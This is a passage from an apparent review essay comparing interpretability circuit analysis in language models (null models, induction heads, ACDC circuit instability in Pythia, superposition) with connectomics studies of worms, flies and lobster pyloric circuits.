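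The highest score has a more basic problem. The arithmetic circuit has 3,412 edges in Llama-7B and 8,923 in Llama-70B. Even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller, their Jaccard overlap would be $3{,}412/8{,}923=0.38$, less than half the reported 0.82. The score would be possible if many features of the larger model shared one counterpart in the smaller, or if the team had trimmed the circuits to equal size first, but the paper describes neither.

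The circuits also leave out attention heads, which matter a great deal for resolving pronouns. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against calling the shared patterns universal. The ranking of the scores may still be informative, since the two Llama models resemble each other most on every task. But the percentages are not usable evidence that different model families share a circuit.

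### Null models for circuits

Null models for circuits in artificial networks could follow the same principle as the distance-preserving model for the worm and keep every property that might produce the pattern for uninteresting reasons. The table lists four proposed models, which adapt the work on brains and take account of the doubts Zambra and colleagues raised.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a surplus over it would mean |
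|---|---|---|
| Untrained copies of the model | Architecture and starting weights | Training contributes to the pattern |
| Weights shuffled within each layer's matrices | Architecture and the sizes of the trained weights | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Random circuits from the same trained model | Number of edges, and of heads and MLP blocks in each layer | The pattern is particular to this circuit |
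| The circuit with its edges rewired | Each component's number of edges, their direction and how many layers they span | Hubs and depth do not explain the pattern |

The shuffle has to move individual weights, because moving whole units along with their connections would only renumber the units. The last null model uses the number of layers an edge spans in place of wiring distance.

Untrained and shuffled models can't perform the task, so a discovery method that looks for the causes of right answers has few to analyze. Researchers could still give each such model the same prompts and keep as many top-scoring edges as the real circuit has. If those edges also formed many triangles, the triangles in the real circuit would be weak evidence about the task. Random circuits drawn from the trained model avoid the problem of running discovery on a model that can't perform the task, and they take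 little compute to produce. They should form connected routes from input to output if the real circuit does, because that requirement alone changes which patterns are likely.

When random circuits serve as the baseline for a similarity score between two models, they have to go through the same matching procedure as the real circuits, because matching alone creates some agreement. A score of 0.71 would be strong evidence of shared structure if random circuits of the same sizes as the real ones overlapped by 0.20 after matching, but weak evidence if they overlapped by 0.65.

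### Induction heads

When interpretability researchers say that a pattern recurs across models, they often mean that a function recurs. The best-known case is the induction head, which continues repeated text. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described it in 2022. If "Lake Baikal" occurs early in a passage and "Lake" appears again, an induction head raises the score of "Baikal" as the next word.

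The simplest version uses two heads. One in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Baikal" records that "Lake" came before it. At the second "Lake", the induction head attends to a position with that record and copies the token there. The circuit for indirect-object identification also uses induction heads to help detect the repeated name.

As a graph, this circuit is a feed-forward triangle in which the input feeds both heads and the first head feeds the second. The mechanism can't be identified from the shape alone, because any two heads in different layers form the same triangle with the input. Identifying an induction head requires knowing where it attends and what it copies. Feed-forward triangles in the fly brain are similarly ambiguous. Most often all three neurons are excitatory, but some triangles contain one inhibitory neuron,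 which probably restrains the target, and others contain two, which probably release the target from inhibition.

A functional pattern also doesn't have to be frequent. A model might need only one working induction head, and a single copy would never qualify as a motif. Milo and colleagues noted that their method would miss patterns that are important but not statistically unusual.

Functional patterns still need a null model. In a common test for induction heads, researchers run the model on a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of that sequence. For each token in the copy, they measure how much of a head's attention goes to the token that came after the same token in the original. With a sequence of 50 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 1.4% on average, so a score of 60% is far beyond chance. A high score establishes only the attention pattern, and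 ablation is needed to show that the model relies on the head.

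## Different wiring, same function

GPT-2 and Pythia can both complete the indirect-object sentences, but they use partly different circuits. Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different systems can perform the same function. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy occurs throughout biology. The classic example, according to *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (2023), is the genetic code, in which several codons can stand for the same amino acid.

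Redundancy means identical parts do identical jobs. *Degeneracy* (2010) gives the example of a jellyfish's pacemaker cells, which all generate the same swimming rhythm. Degenerate parts overlap only partly in what they do, and *Networked buffering* (2010) explains that they respond differently under some conditions. The Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small seem closer to degeneracy than redundancy, since they behave differently from the regular Name Movers until someone disables the regular ones.

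Because of degeneracy, two circuits may do the same job even if their wiring differs by more than normal individual variation. A difference in wiring therefore does not prove a difference in function.

### Twenty million versions of one small circuit

In crabs and lobsters, a small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives the muscles of the stomach. One of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, has three phases. A pacemaker group fires a burst, followed by a neuron called LP and then by a group called PY. All the chemical synapses among them are inhibitory. LP and PY fire as they rebound from the pacemaker's inhibition, and LP rebounds sooner.

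Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how precisely an animal has to set the properties of this circuit. They simulated it with three model neurons and seven synapses. Each of the three synapses onto PY could have six strengths, and each of the other four could have five. The strengths ranged from zero, which means no synapse, to 100 nanosiemens, which is enough to pin the receiving cell's voltage while the input lasts. There were also five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different amounts of each ion channel. The team simulated every combination:

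$$6^3\times 5^4\times(5\times 5\times 6)=20{,}250{,}000.$$

About 4.05 million of these networks (20%) fired in the right order, with a pause after the pacemaker's burst. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter standard based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, and accepted a network only if every feature lay within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 networks, or 2.2% of the full set.

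The accepted networks included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses still covered the whole range of strengths. Some working networks therefore lack a connection that others have at full strength. The seventh synapse, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the accepted networks, and it is also weak in real animals.

Matching the behaviour more closely made little difference. The team chose three accepted networks with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and looked for others that came within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively, and the strengths of most synapses in these groups still varied over the full range.

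The wiring still matters, since almost 98% of the combinations failed. A synaptic strength that works in one network can fail in another, because the result depends on the whole combination. For example, the pacemaker inhibits each of the other neurons through a fast synapse and a slow one. In working networks, the fast synapse onto LP tends to be strong and the slow one weak, while the slow synapse onto PY tends to be strong, so LP starts firing before PY.

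The simulations show what is possible but don't measure how much lobsters actually vary. *Models Wagging the Dog*, by Nowotny and Rabinovich, critically examines whether real circuits have such different parameters and whether a database of models is a suitable way to find out. There is some evidence of variation in animals. Earlier experiments cited by Prinz and colleagues found that ion-channel densities in the same identified neurons differed severalfold between animals, and *Brain's Best Kept Secret* reports that recordings have confirmed structural differences between animals with the same rhythm. But severalfold variation is much narrower than the range of the simulated synapses. Real circuits also have to keep working when chemical modulators alter their neurons and synapses, and Prinz and colleagues note that this requirement could rule out many of the networks they accepted.

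### The worm's withdrawal response

The neuron ASH, which makes both *C. elegans* and *P. pacificus* back away from harmful stimuli, may be an example of degeneracy between species. In *C. elegans*, its axon runs through the middle of the nerve ring, the main bundle of nerve fibres in the head, and connects directly to the command neurons for backward movement. Cook and colleagues found that in *P. pacificus* the axon runs mostly along the outer side of the ring and does not connect directly to those neurons. The signal presumably reaches the muscles through other interneurons, though nobody has established the route by experiment.

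Cook and colleagues suggest that this may be "circuit drift", in which the pathway changes over evolution while the behaviour stays the same. They speculate that the different route lets other parts of the nervous system adjust the response. They also caution that the two behaviours may not be identical, since the responses could differ in timing, for instance. "Backs away from harm" is a coarse description, as is "fires in the right order", which a fifth of the simulated lobster networks satisfied.

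Comparing a single neuron across species can suggest a large change in wiring when comparing its whole group would not, as the neurons for gentle touch show. In *C. elegans*, a touch neuron called AVM sends a branch into the nerve ring, where it contacts command neurons. In *P. pacificus*, AVM has no such branch and has lost many of these synapses. However, the related ALM neurons extend further and meet AVM outside the ring, where they keep their electrical connection to it. As a group, the touch neurons still connect to the command neurons, and the two species respond similarly to gentle touch.

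Compensation is sometimes harder to see. *P. pacificus* lost the neuron AVH, and the most obvious candidate to replace it was AVJ, a neighbour with a similar shape. AVJ gained new synapses, but it did not take over AVH's contacts. Either other neurons compensate for the loss or *P. pacificus* does without AVH's function.

### Many valid circuits in one network

The simulated lobster networks differ from one another whatever method a researcher uses to study them, and so do the two worms. But when a researcher finds two different circuits for one task in a single AI model, the weights are the same in both analyses, and the method may have selected different parts of the model.

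Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The team tested each possible circuit by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 different circuits that still gave the right answer every time.

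They then interpreted each circuit as a sequence of logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. This can happen because the same activity can fit more than one gate. Suppose a hidden unit adds its two inputs, so that its activity is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an AND gate if only 2 counts as "on", and an OR gate if 1 counts as "on" too.

Starting from an algorithm didn't remove the ambiguity. XOR, for example, can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for units that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Units counted as a match only if changing them had the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

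When the team widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer interpretations. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation.

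These tests are lenient in that XOR has only four possible inputs, and a circuit passed if it was right on noisy versions of them. A richer task would give a wrong circuit more chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues also point out that several valid explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. But anyone who takes that view cannot treat a difference between two circuits as evidence of two mechanisms.

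### Seventy-five circuits for a copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the same problem in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target word next, and the rule is the same whichever words appear in the prompt.

The team sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data, using only lowercase words and matching the bands for word length. For a fifth condition, the control, the team sampled words in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, it drew three new sets of prompts and ran ACDC, the edge-deleting algorithm, on five Pythia models. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours. The four larger models perform the task correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every condition,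 but the smallest does so only 30–67% of the time.

In the four larger models, circuits for rare words have more edges than circuits for common ones. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands have an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.366. These differences make the circuits seem specialised by word frequency, and a researcher could easily mistake the low overlap for evidence of separate mechanisms. The table also gives the overlap between circuits from the same band and the accuracy of each circuit on its own and other bands.

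| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Two circuits from the same band overlap only slightly more than two from different bands, though the differences are statistically reliable. Circuits also work almost as well on other bands as on their own. The team calls this "phantom specialization". Drawing new prompts from the same band changed the circuits far more than resampling did in the study by Punzo and colleagues, so we can't assume that resampling makes little difference.

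ACDC's way of deleting edges helps explain the instability. Suppose two routes carry the same information and the model needs only one. In one sample, deleting the first route changes the output by slightly less than the threshold, so ACDC removes it and the second route becomes necessary. In another sample, the change is slightly above the threshold, so ACDC keeps the first route. It can then delete the second, which produces a different circuit for the same model.

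The edges that recur are more informative. Between 57% and 82% of the edges found in all five conditions also appeared in all three repeated extractions, compared with about 1% of the edges found in only one condition. These shared edges provide 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining accuracy gap in every model except the smallest. The shared edges include the standard copying mechanism. In the 1.4B model, for example, all 25 heads with an induction head's attention pattern are in the shared part of the circuit.

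### How well the circuits transfer

The main test starts with the edges common to all conditions, adds the edges specific to one band, and measures how much accuracy rises on that band and on the others. Transfer efficiency is

$$\mathrm{TE}=\frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the circuit's own condition}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the added edges help all conditions equally. The value was 0.81 in the smallest model and 0.97 in the largest, where accuracy rose by 0.756 on the circuit's own band and 0.733 on the others.

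The paper's description of this test conflicts with its results. It defines the added edges as those found in only one condition, and reports elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing. Yet the gains equal the entire difference between the common core and the full circuit. The team therefore probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the core. If so, the test measures how well whole circuits transfer, which still supports the main conclusion but provides less evidence about the edges unique to one band.

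Transfer was also asymmetric, which the averages hide. In the largest model, circuits extracted from rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits extracted from more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The team attributes this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. The results of a second experiment fit that explanation. The team extracted another 75 circuits for choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject when a noun closer to the verb differs in number. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency was again high, at 0.94 to 0.99 among the bands matched for word length.

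In the copying task, a circuit still has a small advantage on its own band, about 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The team suspects that the ablation method causes this, because the advantage disappears when removed edges carry zeros instead of activity from a corrupted prompt. But the three largest models perform close to chance under zero ablation, so there is little performance to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage is about 7 points in two of the models, but it is not statistically significant. Some weak specialisation is therefore still possible.

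In another test, which did not depend on the circuits, the team replaced the residual stream at the final position with activity from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and replacements from the same band worked no better. Word frequency did affect when the models settled on an answer, which happened 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61–72% for common words.

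### Whole components give flattering scores

The way researchers score a circuit can hide how incomplete it is. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges that the discovery method selected. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, so information can also travel along edges that the method left out.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares edge-level and source-level scores for the edges common to all five conditions. Source-level scoring raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%. The latter is higher than the 88% that the largest model's complete circuit achieves at edge level. Two incomplete circuits could therefore both seem to explain a behaviour merely because they contain the same heads.

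### A control with two real mechanisms

The failure to find separate mechanisms would mean little if the tests could not detect them. The team therefore built a task that requires two mechanisms, with the first token of each prompt as a cue for which to use. For one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. For the other, it must look up the query word in a table memorised in training and ignore the rest of the prompt.

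The team trained ten small transformers with four layers and four heads per layer, and seven learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not recall of the memorised answers, while disabling the MLP blocks in those layers impaired recall but not copying. This showed, before the team looked for circuits, that the two rules used different components.

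The usual procedure then distinguished the two rules in all six models. Repeated circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. A circuit for one rule was only 58% accurate on the other in a two-choice test. Transfer efficiency was about −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

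This is good evidence that the tests can detect a complete division of labour, but it doesn't show that they would detect two mechanisms that share most of their parts, or mechanisms that compete inside a large pretrained model. On the copying task, the tests could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all word positions together, so it could miss differences in where an edge matters. The team did not look for specialisation among features inside a component, and the main results come from one model family.

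It is also unclear how many alternative routes the models contain. The team concludes that ACDC's selections are unstable and that different selections can work equally well, but it does not conclude that a model has several independent mechanisms for the task. When the team removed a circuit's edges and kept all the others, accuracy fell to at most 0.44%. This suggests that there is no complete spare circuit, because the removal would have left a fully separate backup intact. Several partly different routes that depend on the same core would fit both this result and the successful transfer.

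### When equivalent circuits diverge

Two circuits that behave alike under the tested conditions may behave differently under others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), for example, describes 100 versions of an extended pyloric model, all with similar rhythms but widely different parameters. The team changed each version's parameters at random, by up to 100% in either direction, and recorded how often the rhythm survived. Some versions tolerated much more disturbance than others, though all were more sensitive to changes in the neurons' ion channels than to changes in synapses. Two lobsters with the same rhythm might therefore respond differently to a drug that blocks one type of channel.

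This objection is strong when the two systems really are different. Two AI models could use different circuits that produce the same outputs on every prompt in a test set, but produce different ones on unusual prompts or after someone prunes some of their weights. The two worms could likewise respond differently to a stronger or longer stimulus. Testing more conditions would narrow the range of circuits that count as equivalent, as the stricter standard did for the lobster networks.

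Divergence means something different when both circuits come from one model. Researchers test a circuit alone by ablating the rest of the model, which never happens in normal use. If two such circuits give different answers to a new prompt, at least one of them lacks something the model uses for that prompt. This is a reason to reject or enlarge a circuit, but it doesn't show that the intact model switches between two mechanisms. For example, the common-word circuits were only 72% accurate on rarer words, which the complete model handles well.

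Damage can also reveal parts missing from a circuit's description, as the knockouts did for the simpler version of the indirect-object circuit. A claim that two circuits are equivalent should therefore specify the inputs and interventions for which researchers have tested it.

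## Same wiring, different activity

A circuit can also change its activity without any change in its wiring. Suppose two neurons inhibit each other and each receives a constant input of 1. The activity of each neuron moves gradually towards its input minus $g$ times the other's activity, or towards zero if that number is negative. They come to rest when

$$x=\max(0,\,1-gy),\qquad y=\max(0,\,1-gx).$$

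The factor $g$ is the strength of the inhibition. If $g$ is 0.5, both neurons settle at about 0.67. If $g$ is 2, even a slight difference in their activity grows until one neuron is at 1 and the other at 0, and they stay there. A connectome could show the same two neurons and the same number of synapses in both cases.

### What a connectome omits

Synapse counts are only a rough guide to $g$. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), a review mainly of fly research, notes that the relationship between synapse count and functional strength is poorly understood and may not be linear. Strength also depends on how readily a synapse releases its transmitter and on the receptors of the receiving cell. Even the sign can be uncertain, since glutamate excites some fly neurons and inhibits others. In *C. elegans*, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites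 AIY by releasing a neuropeptide, a small signalling molecule made of amino acids (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

A synapse's effect also depends on where it sits on the cell. *Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour* describes inhibitory synapses in the fly's learning centre that sit at the root of a dendrite, one of the branches that collect a neuron's input. From there they could block the signals from the entire branch. The microscope images show these positions, but researchers lose them when they reduce the connectome to nodes and weighted edges.

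The images themselves don't show other properties, such as how excitable a neuron is or how quickly it responds. Neurons also release neuropeptides and other substances that diffuse through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor, whether or not a synapse connects the two. Many of these substances are neuromodulators, which change how neurons and synapses behave.

Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder explained the consequences in *From the connectome to brain function* (2013), using small invertebrate circuits whose wiring biologists already knew. When experimenters apply different neuromodulators to the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters, for example, the same neurons produce different versions of the pyloric rhythm, and some can leave that rhythm and join a slower one. The modulators alter ion channels and synaptic strengths, much like changing $g$ in the two-neuron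 example. One wiring diagram therefore contains several possible circuits, and the animal's state helps determine which is active. Two animals' connectomes could match perfectly even if one animal was hungry and the other had just eaten.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues tested how well the wiring of *C. elegans* predicts the flow of signals. They engineered worms in which a pulse of light could activate a single neuron while a microscope recorded calcium levels, a proxy for activity, in the others. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes in each of 113 animals. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these (6%), the second neuron responded reliably enough to count as functionally connected to the first, either directly or through other neurons.

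Pairs of neurons with a direct synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than pairs without one, and the probability fell with the number of steps between them. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs passed an equally strict test for having no functional connection. Since signals also take indirect routes, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, using synapse counts as strengths, signs inferred from gene expression, and standard assumptions about timing. The simulation's predictions of response size had an $R^2$ below zero, so they were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair. The fit improved when the team adjusted the strengths and signs, without adding connections, to match the recordings, but it remained poor.

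Signals outside synapses explain part of the mismatch. The team repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides and some other transmitters. These worms had fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better. In normal worms, for example, activating the neuron RID produces strong responses in three types of neuron that it has no direct synapses with. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four connectomes. In the mutants, the responses were weak or absent. A systematic search found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in mutants. The real number is probably higher, because the search would miss pairs that also communicate through synapses.

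The team immobilised the worms for the recordings, and the genetic changes had made them sluggish, with an average speed of 0.02 millimetres per second instead of the normal 0.15. The simulation's assumptions could also be wrong, in which case the poor fit would be partly due to the model rather than the wiring.

Later work by the same group supports that explanation. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the group trained a model on some of the recorded responses, allowing it only the connections in the connectome. The model then predicted other responses, including some between neurons with no direct synapse. Models with scrambled wiring, or with no restriction on their connections, did poorly. So the wiring contains a lot of information about activity, but researchers need recordings to extract it.

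Summaries of the network match less well between the wiring and signal maps. In another analysis by the group, the sets of neurons that are densely wired together mostly differed from the sets that respond together, except in the pharynx. Few neurons were among the best connected in both maps. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) also found that groups of neurons derived from a wiring-based model differ from the groups in the signal atlas, although the two datasets do not cover the same neurons. Signals may therefore flow quite differently in two species with similar motif counts or rich clubs.

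### Predicting activity in the fly's visual system

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from fly vision. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model of the circuits that detect motion. In simplified notation, the voltage $V_i$ of each neuron follows

$$\tau_i\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-V_i+V_i^{\text{rest}}+\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\sigma_{ij}\,n_{ij}\max(0,V_j)+e_i .$$

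The synapse count $n_{ij}$ comes from the connectome, and the sign $\sigma_{ij}$ comes from gene-expression data. The input $e_i$ is the light reaching the photoreceptors. The unknowns are how slowly the neuron reacts ($\tau_i$), its resting voltage ($V_i^{\text{rest}}$) and the strength of a single synapse ($\alpha_{ij}$). The team assumed that neurons of the same type share these values, which left 734 unknowns in a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

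To find the unknowns, Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using recordings from flies. A second network estimated motion from the neurons' activity at a single instant, so it could not detect motion by itself.

They trained 50 such models and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. For the 32 cell types known to respond more strongly to either brightening or darkening, the median prediction was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect motion in particular directions. When the team kept the wiring but gave the unknowns random values, the models still predicted the responses to brightening and darkening accurately, but they predicted direction poorly. The wiring and signs were therefore enough to predict the responses to brightening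 and darkening, but predicting direction also required training on the task.

Even together, wiring and task did not always determine how a neuron responded. The 50 models fell into three groups for a neuron type called T4c, which preferred upward motion in one group, as it does in real flies, downward motion in another, and neither in the third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the downward group's error was less than half a percent higher than the upward group's. These two groups also differed in whether two of T4c's inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, respond to light or to dark. Recording from T4c alone would identify the right group of models, and so would also show how Mi4 and Mi9 respond.

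### How recordings make up for missing parameters

*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a theory of when this works. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar simulated a "teacher" network that represents the real brain and trained a "student" network to reproduce its activity. The two networks have the same connections, but their neurons and synapses have different properties. If the student learns only to perform the teacher's task, its internal activity often differs from the teacher's. If it also has to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its remaining neurons can match the teacher's too.

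The two-neuron example suggests why. If a researcher doesn't know $g$ but records the first neuron at 0.67, then $g$ must be 0.5 and the second neuron must also be at 0.67. If the first neuron is at 1, the second must be at 0, but $g$ could be any value of 1 or more. A recording can therefore determine the activity without determining every parameter.

The number of recordings needed depends on the dimension of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns in it, not on the size of the network. If a thousand neurons mostly combine ten patterns, recording a few dozen well-chosen neurons might be enough, though that figure is only illustrative. This is encouraging for large brains. However, the student and teacher in these simulations obey the same kind of equations, whereas the worm's neurons also communicate through neuropeptides, which a model of its synapses leaves out.

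Sparse wiring also helps, because it leaves fewer strengths to estimate. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on small artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. For each network, they trained a copy on the same task, with the same wiring but without access to the original's parameters. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the median correlation between the activity of a neuron and its copy was 0.85. At 80%, it was 0.38. When the copies also had noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

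### Predictions from wiring alone

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted the function of neurons without training a model. The fly's eye is a hexagonal grid of light-sensing units, and each unit has its own Tm1 neuron deeper in the brain. Seung mapped which Tm1 neurons connect to each Dm3 neuron, a kind of cell that nobody had recorded from. A typical Dm3 neuron receives strong input from three Tm1 neurons in a row. The maps are about four times as long as they are wide, and each of the three Dm3 types has maps that point along a different main axis of the grid. Seung therefore predicted that each type responds best to lines or edges at its own angle. Each type also mainly inhibits Dm3 cells of the other two types, which could sharpen this preference.

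Kyllmann and Keesey report that later recordings confirmed the Dm3 prediction. The recordings come from *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (Currier and Clandinin, 2025), which compared connectome-based predictions with the visual responses of 43 fly cell types. The predictions were accurate for orientation tuning but surprisingly poor for receptive field size (how much of the visual scene a neuron responds to).

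*Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025), a conference abstract covering more than 90 cell types, reports that adding up the activity of a neuron's inputs, weighted by their connections, describes its response poorly because strong inputs have a disproportionate influence. Dm3 may have been a favourable case, since Tm1 is by far its strongest input. The abstract also reports that neurons with similar responses tend to have similar wiring, but the reverse does not necessarily hold. Neurons matched across brains by their connections may therefore respond differently.

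Several recent experiments have tested other predictions. *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* (2026) examines a group of neurons that connect to the axons of the giant fibres, which trigger a fly's escape jump. The wiring suggested that this group could influence the escape. When researchers stimulated the giant fibres just below the level needed for a reliable response, the jump and flight muscles responded about 20% of the time. When they also activated the group with light, the muscles responded nearly every time. Kyllmann and Keesey describe another 2026 study, in which researchers used the connectome to predict how flight commands open a fly's breathing holes and then confirmed the pathway experimentally.

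These successes show that researchers can use wiring to form correct and unexpected hypotheses, and *Linking structure and function* (2025) concludes that fly connectomes already allow researchers to predict function from structure. But researchers choose which predictions to test, and confirmations are easier to publish than failures, so these examples do not show how often such predictions hold. The comparison of 43 cell types is better evidence of that, and its results were mixed.

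### No hidden variables in an AI model

Researchers who have an AI model's file avoid most of this gap, because the file contains the signs and strengths of connections and the unit properties that a connectome omits. Nothing diffuses between units, so running the model is a complete simulation. The nearest equivalent of an animal's internal state is the text the model has processed so far, which researchers can also see. They can find out what happens when one unit becomes active by running the model again, whereas Randi and colleagues needed 113 worms to study this in neurons.

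Even so, the weights alone do not show which connections matter for a task. For example, a tiny network might have one input $x$, two hidden units $a=\max(0,x-5)$ and $c=\max(0,x)$, and the output $y=10a+c$.

| Input x | Signal through the weight of 10 | Signal through the weight of 1 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 20 | 7 | 27 |

If every input in the task is below 5, the strong connection never carries a signal and only the weak one affects the output. Ranking the connections by weight would then reverse their order of importance. A connection can also be active but carry no information. If $a$ were always 3, it would add 30 to every output and could not help to tell one input from another. Mice seem to have idle connections too, since The Transmitter mentions widespread "silent" synapses that do not send signals. Researchers cannot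 identify such a synapse from a connectome, but they could find the model's idle connection by running the model a few times.

The example also shows why nonlinear units make it risky to generalise from a test set. The network behaves like $y=x$ for all positive inputs up to 5, so tests restricted to that range could not distinguish it from a network without the unit $a$, but at $x=7$ the two networks' outputs differ by 20.

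### Connections that change with the input

Attention makes the strength of a connection depend on the text. A head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}Wh_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $h_j$ is the information at position $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is the match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$. The matrix $W$, which determines what the head copies, stays the same for every text, but the model calculates the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ anew each time.

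Suppose a head in the indirect-object circuit attends to only two names, with scores of 4 for "Mary" and 0 for "John". It then gives "Mary" 98% of its attention and "John" 2%. If the names swap roles in the next sentence, the percentages swap too, so the connection from "Mary" to the end of the sentence becomes about 55 times weaker, although the model's weights have not changed. Averaged over both sentences, each name receives 50%, so the head looks as if it always divides its attention evenly. Researchers who compare heads in two models by their average attention could therefore mistake a head that selects one name for a head that mixes both.

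Attention somewhat resembles neuromodulation, which also selects among the connections that the wiring allows. But a neuromodulator usually acts on many cells for seconds or longer, while attention can change from one token to the next. Researchers can also read the attention weights directly. This comparison is an inference from the two literatures.

### More features than neurons

Another difficulty is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting each neuron take part in several. Consider a layer with four neurons, A, B, C and D. There are six ways to choose two of them, so the layer can represent six features, each by switching on one pair. A unit in the next layer can detect the feature AB by calculating

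$$\max(0,\,A+B-1),$$

which is 1 if both neurons are on and 0 if only one is. Five similar units detect the other features. As long as only one feature is present at a time, all six detectors work perfectly. If AB and CD are present together, all four neurons are on and every detector responds, including the four whose features are absent. Superposition therefore works best when features are rare.

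Neuron A takes part in three features and connects equally strongly to three detectors. When an input contains the feature AC, A also sends a signal to the detector for AB, but that detector stays at zero because B is off. Neither the weight from A nor A's activity is enough to tell which feature is present. That requires looking at combinations of neurons, which sparse autoencoders attempt to do.

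Superposition also makes it harder to compare models. There are 720 ways to assign six named features to the six pairs. There are 24 ways to reorder the four neurons, which leaves 30 arrangements that no reordering can turn into one another. Two separately trained networks could therefore represent the same six features and still have no correct one-to-one pairing of their neurons. Neuroscientists face a related problem, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. He and colleagues include this "mixed selectivity" among the issues the two fields share.

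### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In the 2017 paper "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how useful complete data is. They studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Others had already reconstructed the wiring of its roughly 3,500 transistors from photographs. Jonas and Kording could record from every transistor and remove any of them, and they could check their conclusions against what engineers already knew about how the chip works.

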